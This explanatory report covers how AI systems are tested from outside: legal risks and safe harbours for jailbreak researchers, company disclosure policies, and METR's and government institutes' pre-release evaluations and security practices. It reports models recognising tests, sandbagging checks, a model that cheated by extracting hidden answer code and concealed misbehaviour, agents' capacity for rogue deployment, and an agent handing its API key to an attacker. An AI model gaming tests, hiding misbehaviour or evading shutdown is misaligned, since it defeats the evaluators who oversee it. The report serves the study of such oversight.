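These objections are strong, but most are reasons to improve the calculation rather than abandon it. An auditor could report the ratio at the employer's real cut-off, show the employer's own results separately from the pooled ones, and give the selection rate for applicants with no recorded group. Gerchick and colleagues recommend several changes like these. They also want wider access to the tools, which would help an auditor explain a disparity but isn't needed to measure one. Finding out how recruiters use the scores would take more work, including interviews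 and time inside the company.

Even a better method of calculating bias would depend on records that the vendor can refuse to release. Groves and colleagues suggest that future laws place audit duties on vendors and hiring platforms as well as on employers. New York City could not easily do this, because its powers cover employers within the city and most vendors are based elsewhere.

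## Researchers who test without an invitation

Unlike New York's bias auditors, many researchers who study chatbots never ask the developer for anything. They open an ordinary account and test the public product. They have no contract requiring them to keep their results secret or guaranteeing them continued access, and the terms of service they accepted often forbid the tests. For example, a researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to build a weapon has to ask it, and asking alone can break the rules.

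When Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* in 2024, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much uninvited testing, including jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The 23 authors knew of researchers who had lost their accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so readers can't tell how many cases there were. In the one case they described, an artist had found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Lost subscription fees soon come to hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to start again.

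A developer could also sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims over unauthorised access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over breaking technical protections on copyrighted work. Longpre and colleagues gave examples from related disputes, in which security researchers had faced claims under the first law and OpenAI had argued in court that the New York Times hacked its model while gathering evidence for a copyright case. Researchers said in informal conversations with the team that fear of the consequences had led them to choose tamer subjects or share findings only with close contacts. The team concedes that these conversations missed anyone whom the risks had put off entirely. Much of the work concentrated on Meta's Llama models, partly because anyone who has downloaded the weights can test them without an account.

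### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith under stated rules. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to offer two kinds, one legal and one technical.

Under the legal safe harbour, the company would treat the research as authorised access, not sue over bypassed technical protections, and waive any conflicting terms of service. In return, the researcher would leave other people's data alone, avoid disrupting the service, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who kept to these rules would qualify, with or without a university post, and a court could check afterwards whether they had. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important point was that the company should not be the sole judge of good faith. They looked to governments for protection from criminal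 law, which no company can promise, because generating certain images is a crime in some places whatever the purpose.

A company can keep its promise not to sue and still lock a researcher out, so the technical safe harbour would protect the researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to provide it. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, give them access through their own accounts and answer for any misuse. Or the company could explain its suspensions, hear appeals and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. The first method takes the choice of researchers away from the company, but the company could still agree to work with only a few friendly institutions.

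The authors published an open letter with the paper in March 2024, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed it, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* notes that Cohere permitted adversarial testing without making an explicit legal promise. None of the seven developers the authors reviewed offered comprehensive protection.

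In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. CyberScoop reported that it builds on the US Justice Department's decision four years earlier to stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research. Each developer decides whether to adopt the safe harbour.

### One flaw, several developers

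Even a researcher with full legal protection may not know where to send a finding. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on its rivals' models too, and telling one company doesn't alert the others. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal with 34 authors, focuses on this problem. Two of them, Longpre and Appel (2025), summarised it for a wider audience in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

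Their first recommendation was a standard report, in which the researcher identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and says which policy it violates. For a harmful answer, the researcher should also state how often it appears, since a chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in 500 attempts is a different problem from one that gives it every time. The second was that each developer run a disclosure programme that accepts anonymous reports and covers safety as well as security, and promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules. Many companies offered only an email address. The third was a coordination centre, which would pass each report to every affected company, set a period of secrecy while they made repairs, and then inform the public.

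Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that they asked for different information and classified harms in incompatible ways. Reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Their prototype tool, FLARE-AI, produces a single report from as few as six answers and lists the organisations that should receive it. When it launched in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them, so researchers still had to do most of the forwarding themselves.

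### What OpenAI protects

OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, updated in November 2025, refers researchers to the rules of the company's bug bounty, which pays up to $20,000 for a report of a software flaw. The rules promise safe harbour to anyone who follows them.

The 2023 version of OpenAI's policy spelled out its promise of legal protection. OpenAI would treat the research as authorised and exempt from copyright law's ban on circumvention, waive terms of service that interfered with it, and take no legal action over accidental breaches. These commitments are close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but the policy lacks the technical half. The waiver ought to rule out suspension for breaking the terms, but OpenAI did not promise an appeal or the restoration of accounts closed in error.

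**Conditions.** Researchers may test only the listed systems. If they find confidential material, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. The 2023 version gave source code and model weights as examples, so an uninvited researcher who found leaked weights could not legitimately use them for white-box testing. Researchers must also report flaws without attaching conditions. In 2023 OpenAI refused safe harbour to anyone who reported a flaw "under threat of full disclosure", so a researcher who set the company a deadline for repairs might have lost protection.

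**Confidentiality.** As of November 2025, OpenAI's bounty rules require researchers to keep a flaw secret until the security team authorises its release. The team aims to do so within 90 days of the report, but researchers still need authorisation if it takes longer. Under the 2024 proposal, the duty of secrecy would have ended with the agreed period.

**Harmful model behaviour.** The systems listed in 2023 were all internet and cloud infrastructure. OpenAI's later rules exclude jailbreaks and harmful or false answers from the bounty and direct researchers to a separate form. They still extend safe harbour to "model issues research conducted in accordance with this policy". Someone who gets ChatGPT to give dangerous instructions therefore has some legal protection but usually cannot expect payment. It is less clear whether the confidentiality rule also applies to this research. If a jailbreak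 counts as a vulnerability, an academic who published a paper about one without OpenAI's permission would lose the safe harbour.

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a second bounty, for safety problems. It mainly covers agents, AI systems that take actions for a user. An attack that uses hostile text on a web page to hijack someone's agent qualifies if it works at least half the time. This programme, too, excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological weapons.

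### How Anthropic's terms differ

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025 and still in force in June 2026, excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic welcomes emails about jailbreaks but does not clearly extend its safe harbour to the testing that finds them. It also keeps the right to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, which Longpre and colleagues objected to in 2024. Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy has the same clause.

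Anthropic promises never to stop a researcher from reporting a similar flaw to other developers, an exception that OpenAI's confidentiality clause lacks. It also says it supports the right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. But researchers must wait for written confirmation, and Anthropic gives no target date for it.

Both companies set much stricter terms in the programmes that pay for jailbreaks. The table draws on the companies' own pages and on *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

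| Way to report a jailbreak | Open to | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, feedback form | Anyone | None | Unclear |
| OpenAI, private campaigns | Accepted applicants | Bounty | Non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings |
| Anthropic, email | Anyone | None stated | Unclear |
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Only with consent, even after a repair |
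| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | Anyone | None | Allowed once the timing is agreed |

The $35,000 is for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful questions, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* leaves the grading to Anthropic's "sole criteria and discretion". Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the greater openness of the cyber channel to outside pressure. The US government had reportedly cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of what it could do in cyberattacks. If they are right, Anthropic could open its biological programme in the same way. Leaked details of a biological jailbreak might do more damage, which would justify keeping the prompts secret for longer, but not forbidding a researcher to say, after the repair, that the safeguards had once failed.

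Other developers offer less. Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products, which let users flag a bad answer but not describe the method that produced it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Both authors have a stake in the subject, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release.

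### What uninvited researchers can and cannot find out

Uninvited researchers choose their own questions. A company facing copyright claims has little reason to commission a study of whether its image generator copies films, and an outsider carried out such a study of Midjourney. Outsiders also test the released product, with its filters and latest update, while an invited evaluator may have examined an earlier version. There are also many outside researchers, and they have published evidence of safeguards that failed when users wrote in less common languages and of a method for removing safeguards through the companies' customisation services.

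They can also publish without asking the developer, which evaluators under contract often can't do. But under the policies described above, a researcher who publishes before the company agrees may lose the safe harbour. Anyone who joins a private bounty programme gives up the freedom to publish without permission entirely.

Uninvited researchers usually can't see why a system behaved as it did. When a chatbot refuses a request, Longpre and colleagues point out, the model may have declined, a separate filter may have caught the question, or the website may have cut off the answer. Without the developer's records, which would show the cause, a researcher may credit the model with caution that comes from a filter, and other companies that build on the model may not use that filter. The developer can also change the product during a study, so a second researcher who gets different results can't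 tell whether the first made a mistake. Uninvited researchers can't examine unreleased models or internal records either, so their tests can show that a safeguard fails but rarely that a developer's account of its own precautions is true.

### Telling research from abuse

Developers restrict these tests mainly because a researcher and a criminal can type the same words. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a 2026 case in which a scientist asked Claude to help draft a grant proposal for modifying the chikungunya virus, partly to study how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can have legitimate purposes, and Anthropic could not tell what the users it blocked intended. It closed the accounts because they combined sensitive research with attempts to hide the users' locations and activities. That rule is sensible for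 biology, but it could also catch safety testers, who have good reason to use a spare account and disguise the purpose of their questions if they expect to be suspended.

Longpre and colleagues answer that a safe harbour protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules, so a criminal gains nothing by claiming to be a researcher. This argument is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the event, but weaker for account bans, because a company has to decide whether to block someone while the dangerous requests are still arriving. Vetting researchers in advance would help with that decision, but it would disadvantage those without an institution behind them.

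Developers also doubt that paying for jailbreaks works. OpenAI says that model safety issues are not discrete bugs that can be fixed directly, and Google says that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also suspect that companies stay silent to protect themselves legally, since acknowledging a report creates a record that could help someone sue for negligence, but they offer no direct evidence that this explains any company's silence.

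Developers still close researchers' accounts by mistake under the current rules. On October 23, 2026, a security researcher known as log4j said that OpenAI had closed his account, which held about $500 of credit, for "cyber abuse". He had been using OpenAI's software to take apart the code of his own Samsung television. Because he was not testing OpenAI's models, a safe harbour for AI evaluation would not have covered him. OpenAI apologised and restored the account after 11 days, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). By then the case had caused a public argument, and an OpenAI researcher had said that the company never meant to ban such work. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have appeal procedures, but none has published a standard time limit for deciding an appeal, according to the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có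 thể khóa tài khoản vì lý do*. A less prominent researcher could wait much longer than 11 days, and a study that depends on the account would stop in the meantime.

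## Testing unreleased models: METR and CAISI, 2025 to 2026

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot once it is released, but testing it earlier requires an invitation from the developer. Invited evaluators often also receive information about how the developer trained the model. In return, they usually sign a confidentiality agreement, and the developer may get to approve what they publish.

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit under its present name in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with developers, and the other three covered Chinese models whose developers did not take part. METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies give it access to models and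 tokens, the units of text they charge by.

### Three weeks with GPT-5

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, METR spent three weeks evaluating the version that reasons in writing before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document published with the model, summarises the work. METR looked for three dangers: that the model might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, that it might sabotage AI development or mislead researchers about its own abilities, and that it might manage "rogue replication" (getting and keeping the resources to run on its own while evading shutdown).

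METR mainly measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. To calculate it, METR estimates how long each of a set of software tasks takes a skilled person, mostly by having people do them. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 5 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. The time horizon of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, was 1 hour 30 minutes. The increase fitted the long-term trend, and METR thought the result was far too low for the model to pose any of the three dangers.

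OpenAI also let METR read the model's written reasoning in some tests, which makes this grey-box access. An automated monitor checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR's staff then read some of the reasoning and found that the model sometimes considered whether it was being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly identified METR's task.

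METR concluded that all three dangers were unlikely and would probably stay unlikely after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. It wanted this margin because the dangers can arise from use inside OpenAI or from theft of the weights, so if it had found a serious risk, the best time for precautions would already have passed when it got access. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before release is inadequate for managing such risks.

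### The assurance checklist

Clean transcripts are reassuring only if the model's written reasoning accurately reflects how it reached its answers. If OpenAI had penalised the model during training for writing about cheating, it might have learned to cheat without writing about it, and the transcripts would have looked just as clean. METR had not watched the training, so it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about facts that could make METR's results misleading.

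The system card summarises some of the answers. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It said that the abilities METR had measured were consistent with the increase in computing power used for training, and that it saw no particular reason to expect this model's reasoning to be harder to monitor than METR assumed. OpenAI also knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and of no internal tool or technique that would drastically improve the model's performance.

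Broad questions like these suit an auditor new to a company, who can ask whether any internal result contradicts the auditor's own without knowing which tests the company has run. METR was much more confident in its conclusions than in earlier pre-release evaluations, and it credited the background information from OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) highlights two advances in method, the checklist and the automated review of the model's reasoning.

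When METR used the checklist again in November 2025, it stated that it had not verified OpenAI's assurances and was assuming they were true. Readers of an AAL-1 audit have to make the same assumption about a company's formal statements. The wording of the answers also matters, because a model under no "direct" pressure to hide its reasoning might still have learned to do so indirectly. Even an honest answer can be wrong, because a company can only report the contradictory evidence known to whoever answers the questions.

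### OpenAI's approval of the text

METR shared an interim report with OpenAI on August 1, six days before the release. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed on the forum LessWrong what was redacted from the public version of METR's report: details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. He said the redactions didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone. Readers can't check this, and they have only a summary of OpenAI's answers, so they can't examine the exact statements METR relied on.

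METR included a "note on independence" in its GPT-5 report and another in its November evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. In the November note, METR said it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. Both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR said it had not changed any conclusion because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

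Under these terms, the checklist has the awkward side effect that the more an evaluator learns from the company, the more of the evaluator's conclusions the company can block. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public, which would include scores that others could reproduce after the release. It needed approval to publish anything that depended on OpenAI's assurances.

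### A faulty version in November

METR's log of the November evaluation gives a day-by-day account of how such work proceeds:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| November 4 | METR gets an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| November 5 | METR gains access to the model's reasoning and sends OpenAI the checklist |
| November 7 | METR gets a second version |
| November 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical parts of the checklist |
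| November 11 | OpenAI tells METR that the second version is final |
| November 12 | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected that version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests |
| November 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |
| November 19 | METR publishes |

METR collected its main results after the warning, so it had at most a week to produce the figures it published. If the warning had come a week later, METR would have published unreliable results. OpenAI had told METR that a version was final before discovering that it might be faulty, and there is no sign that OpenAI was hiding anything.

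The interface also limited METR's testing. METR's software sent requests to the model through OpenAI's Responses API, which had no setting for requesting several answers at once. The software therefore used more tokens for each action, and METR compensated with the largest token budget it had ever allowed. The channel that displayed the model's reasoning came without "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the provider keeps no copy of what passes through it, so OpenAI could have kept METR's test questions and prepared later models for them. METR looked for sandbagging in the reasoning from only 81 runs, and said it hoped to analyse the reasoning from all its main tests in future.

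METR also narrowed the scope of its evaluation. With GPT-5, it had considered whether the model could sabotage work inside OpenAI. In November it left out most of this question, partly because a convincing assessment might have required much deeper collaboration with the developer. Limited access can therefore determine both which dangers an evaluation covers and how well it covers them.

To allow for late testing, METR also estimated how far OpenAI's models might advance over the following six months if the existing trend held. Its worst case was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it adopted 20 hours as a more conservative upper limit. The estimate depended partly on how long OpenAI might use a model internally before releasing one of similar ability, which METR had assumed to be 60 days. OpenAI then gave METR confidential information that, in METR's view, justified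 the 20-hour limit. Readers can follow the rest of the calculation, but they have to trust METR's judgment of that information.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI gave METR wider access in June 2026, for tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR (2026), the company supplied the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual safeguards, along with the raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own agent software. OpenAI also told METR about incidents involving the model and updated its answers to a questionnaire that METR had written for an assessment of four companies that spring.

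The time horizon was nevertheless harder to measure than before, because the model cheated. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating attempts as successes instead of failures had raised the estimate only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes.

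METR considered none of the June figures robust. It still judged, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. METR therefore relied more on the developer's evidence and less on its own measurement than it had for GPT-5.

OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and had reported this to METR. METR found that reassuring, because a company that notices these problems would probably notice worse ones. It argued that a later model with a much cleaner record might be better behaved or merely better at avoiding detection. METR wrote that determining which is true requires deep access to the company's internal systems, so a traditional evaluation before release can't do it. METR staff tested such systems during 2026, in separate projects inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

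As in November, OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR repeated its note on independence almost word for word.

On September 22, 2026, METR published a summary of its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. METR calls the evaluation independent and lists it as a partnership, but readers cannot tell from either description whether Anthropic could block a conclusion. METR also lists its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as a partnership, and OpenAI could block a conclusion in that one. METR's *Featured Research* gives the same label to the assessment of four companies, which had no right to approve the report. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish. That should cover METR, which has evaluated Claude models since 2023, but a general statement to the press is weaker evidence than the terms of a particular agreement.

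### How CAISI learned an unfamiliar system

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also had an agreement with OpenAI. In July 2025 the two worked together on the security of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says that CAISI received early access, which helped its team understand how the product was built, and that it later tested the released version.

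The team found two previously unknown flaws. At first it thought OpenAI's other security measures made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it found a way past those measures by combining conventional cybersecurity methods with methods specific to AI agents. The resulting attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

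An evaluator with a strict deadline might have stopped after the first analysis and honestly but wrongly reported that the two flaws were harmless. All that changed afterward was that the team understood the surrounding system better. This is a single case, reported by OpenAI, which had reason to choose one that ended with a quick repair. But it clearly shows the difference between having access to a system and knowing it well enough to judge a finding.

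In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, which had longer to learn, began looking for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI strengthened them in response before the next round of testing. The two teams met about once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans accounts, so the institute's testers avoided the suspensions that interrupt uninvited researchers.

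The AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports and judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. It has publicly welcomed OpenAI's account of the collaboration. The arrangement was good for the safeguards, but it made the institute's verdict less independent, because the institute was partly judging repairs it had helped to design. New York's hiring auditors disagreed among themselves about the same problem.

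### The Frontier Risk Report

Most of these evaluations covered one model or product around the time of its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, instead examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission.

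Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR also used questionnaires and other exchanges to collect non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and a public report. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

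METR concluded that in February and March 2026, agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it robust enough to survive a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. In its *Progress Report March* (2026), METR says the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it state this conclusion without caveats that earlier projects had needed. The companies still supplied some of the evidence, including incident reports and statements that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible.

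When METR assesses a company rather than a model, it can repeat the assessment at regular intervals without waiting for a release. It can also examine models that the company may use internally for months or never sell. This partly solves the problem of lateness that METR had raised with GPT-5.

The publication terms were also more generous to the evaluator than in the work on OpenAI's models:

| Assessment by METR | Access to models | Information from the company | Company's control over publication |
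|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The model, with its reasoning in some tests | Background information and checklist answers | OpenAI reviewed the text |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two versions, with reasoning through a separate channel | Checklist answers | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Most capable internal models, with raw reasoning | Capabilities, internal use, monitoring and pace of progress | Companies could withhold their own non-public information but not block the report |
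| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final and "railfree" versions, with raw reasoning | Updated questionnaire answers and incident reports | OpenAI had to approve the text |

The companies received a draft of the Frontier Risk Report a week before publication, as a courtesy and not for approval. In response to their comments, METR made minor corrections and added some information. METR had less freedom in its next evaluation for OpenAI, a month later.

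METR let the companies redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. It mentioned a redaction in the report only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. At the top of the report, METR stated that none of the unmentioned redactions had been important to its conclusions.

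METR's statement that the missing details were unimportant is some evidence, because METR had seen them and staked its reputation on the claim. But readers can't tell whether a company removed one detail or twenty, or whether another evaluator would have agreed. A count of the redactions, with a word or two on the subject of each, would have helped readers judge the claim without revealing the content.

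METR openly acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that it accepted some redactions a more combative evaluator might have resisted. It also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and trying not to invite comparisons between companies. As a result, readers could not tell which of the four companies was the most careful. METR takes no fee, so the pressure on it comes from its need for access rather than from money.

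### How silent exit can mislead readers

Each company could leave the pilot without any public announcement at any point before it approved the disclosure of its non-public information. METR could already have shown the company its private report by then, so a company that disliked the report could withdraw without the public learning that it had taken part.

An invented example shows the effect on readers. Suppose 20 companies enter such an assessment and 6 of them have a serious problem. Three of the 6 leave after reading their private reports, and everyone else stays. The published report then covers 17 companies, 3 with a serious problem. Readers would put the rate at about 18%, although it was 30% among the companies that the evaluator examined. More generally, if a share p of the companies has a serious problem and each of these leaves with probability q, the share in the published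 report is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

Even if every statement in such a report is accurate, it would be a mistake to treat the companies that stayed as typical of those that started. New York's impact ratios had a similar weakness, since some employers paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

All four companies named in the Frontier Risk Report stayed, so silent exit does not bias its findings about them in this way. The option to leave could still have influenced what METR wrote about them. METR knew throughout the process that any participant could leave and withdraw its evidence, which gave each company some bargaining power even if it never threatened to go.

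The option was arguably reasonable in a first attempt, because the companies were joining an unfamiliar process voluntarily and some might have refused if a later withdrawal would look like an admission of guilt. In later rounds, METR could offer less protection by naming the participants at the start. This might deter some companies, but it would let readers see who had dropped out. The four original companies already have little of this protection left, because readers would notice their absence from a second report. METR lists a second exercise, covering August to October 2026.

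### What developers want from outside tests

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI companies, set out the developers' view of this work in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published three days before the release of GPT-5. The paper distinguishes three uses of outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's own assessment by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. They can test the developer's safety claims with their own methods, which the Forum calls robustness. Or they can supplement the developer's staff with specialist knowledge, for instance in biology, without judging the developer's claims.

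METR's time-horizon tests and the attempts to break OpenAI's safeguards are examples of robustness work. Confirmation is closer to an audit, and the Forum acknowledges its limits. Repeating a test requires a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, which are often difficult to obtain. Reading the company's safety argument shows a reviewer how the safeguards are supposed to work, but not how they perform under stress. The Forum also thinks a review of test methods is most valuable early, while the developer can still change them. This supports METR's complaint that it arrived after the best time for precautions.

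The Forum holds that outside assessments complement a developer's internal safety work but do not replace it, because internal teams know their own systems deeply. It recommends that developers bring in outsiders at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, give them "only the minimum information necessary", and protect secrets such as training data and weights. It also says assessors should show that they can keep material secure before they receive it. METR accepts part of this reasoning. It has published its own approach to protecting confidential information and thinks it reasonable for developers to check reports for secrets.

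The Forum is right that insiders know more. METR needed OpenAI's answers to interpret its own results, and CAISI needed time with the product to understand what it had found. But that also makes the minimum-information rule hard to apply, because neither side can be sure in advance what an evaluator will need. When CAISI's team first dismissed the two flaws it found, it did not know which further details of the system would change its mind. If the developer alone decides what is necessary, an evaluator can miss a danger because nobody at the company thought the relevant information was worth sharing.

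## Protecting the developer's secrets: METR's practice and the RUSI framework

The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to show that they can keep secrets before a developer shares any. This matters more for METR than for most evaluators, because it has held confidential information from four competing developers at once. In February 2026, METR published an outline of its precautions.

### METR's rules for its own staff

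METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within METR. The level appears as a prefix on documents and chat channels, so staff don't have to remember it. Nobody can share a document outside METR without first marking it for release.

METR applies some of its tightest restrictions to unreleased models. When a developer gives METR access to one, METR invents an animal name for it, such as "playful-panda". Staff use this name even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and they call its developer the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers working on that evaluation can query the model or read its answers. They also work on a secret copy of METR's testing and analysis software, presumably because changes made to suit one model could reveal something about it.

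METR checks the background of new employees and trains each one individually, with mock questioning on sensitive subjects. It logs slips and near misses and reviews them. Its list of easy mistakes includes revealing meeting names on the displays outside meeting rooms and betting on prediction markets. Confirming that METR does not have access to something is also a mistake, because if an employee denies having three developers' new models and declines to comment on a fourth, the listener can guess that METR has the fourth.

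These rules also limit what the public hears. Staff may comment on developers only on the basis of public information. Outside official publications, they should also avoid sweeping claims, such as that no laboratory is close to a certain capability, even though few other outsiders would know whether such a claim was true. It would be hard to do without this rule, because someone who has seen several companies' unreleased models can't set that knowledge aside when comparing them.

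METR's technical controls include phishing-resistant logins, a list of approved devices and software, and automatic alerts. These controls helped METR earn SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of an organisation's security controls on a given date but not how well they work over the following months.

### Two security incidents

METR (2026) disclosed two incidents on August 31. The first happened in March 2026, a month after METR described its precautions, and the second in May.

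In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that was meant to be accessible only through a Google login. The application, which an AI had largely written, had a flaw that turned off the login without warning, leaving the server open for several days. An attacker found the server and got an agent's API key, the code that lets a program use a model, by asking the agent for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free.

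METR's internal barriers limited the damage, because the researcher had no access to sensitive material and the key worked only for public models. But METR didn't notice the theft for weeks. Its own evaluations use enormous amounts of text and often produce odd errors, so heavy use didn't look suspicious. METR also had no bill to check and no way to set a spending limit on the key.

In May, METR received a warning that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a query tool through the website where it publishes transcripts, and a bug in the tool gave access to unpublished data. The database should have contained only results from non-sensitive models, but METR had mistakenly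 included some output from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty. The hackers had tried the same tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

METR believes nobody gained access to sensitive information in either incident. Its security consultant, Calif, confirmed METR's findings on the March theft and made its own assessment, but outsiders have only METR's account. METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, tightened its rules on using METR credentials on personal machines, added spending alerts where possible and hired a head of security.

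### What disclosure does to trust

A developer could reasonably be alarmed by this account, because METR made elementary mistakes while holding several competitors' secrets. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* put the weeks of delay in its headline. But an evaluator that has never reported a breach may have had none, missed one or concealed one, and the developer can't tell which. If developers dropped every evaluator that disclosed a breach, the others would learn not to disclose theirs.

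METR had already told the developer whose credits the attacker used, and it showed the text of the disclosure to several AI companies before publication. The disclosure does not seem to have ended METR's main relationships with developers. METR published an evaluation of an Anthropic model in September and the results of a project inside OpenAI in October, although the companies may have agreed to this work before August 31.

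### The RUSI matrix

METR's precautions are one organisation's answer to a problem that every evaluator and developer faces. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to set out common terms for this problem in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. The paper draws on 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of AI developers, and on three online workshops held between October and December 2025.

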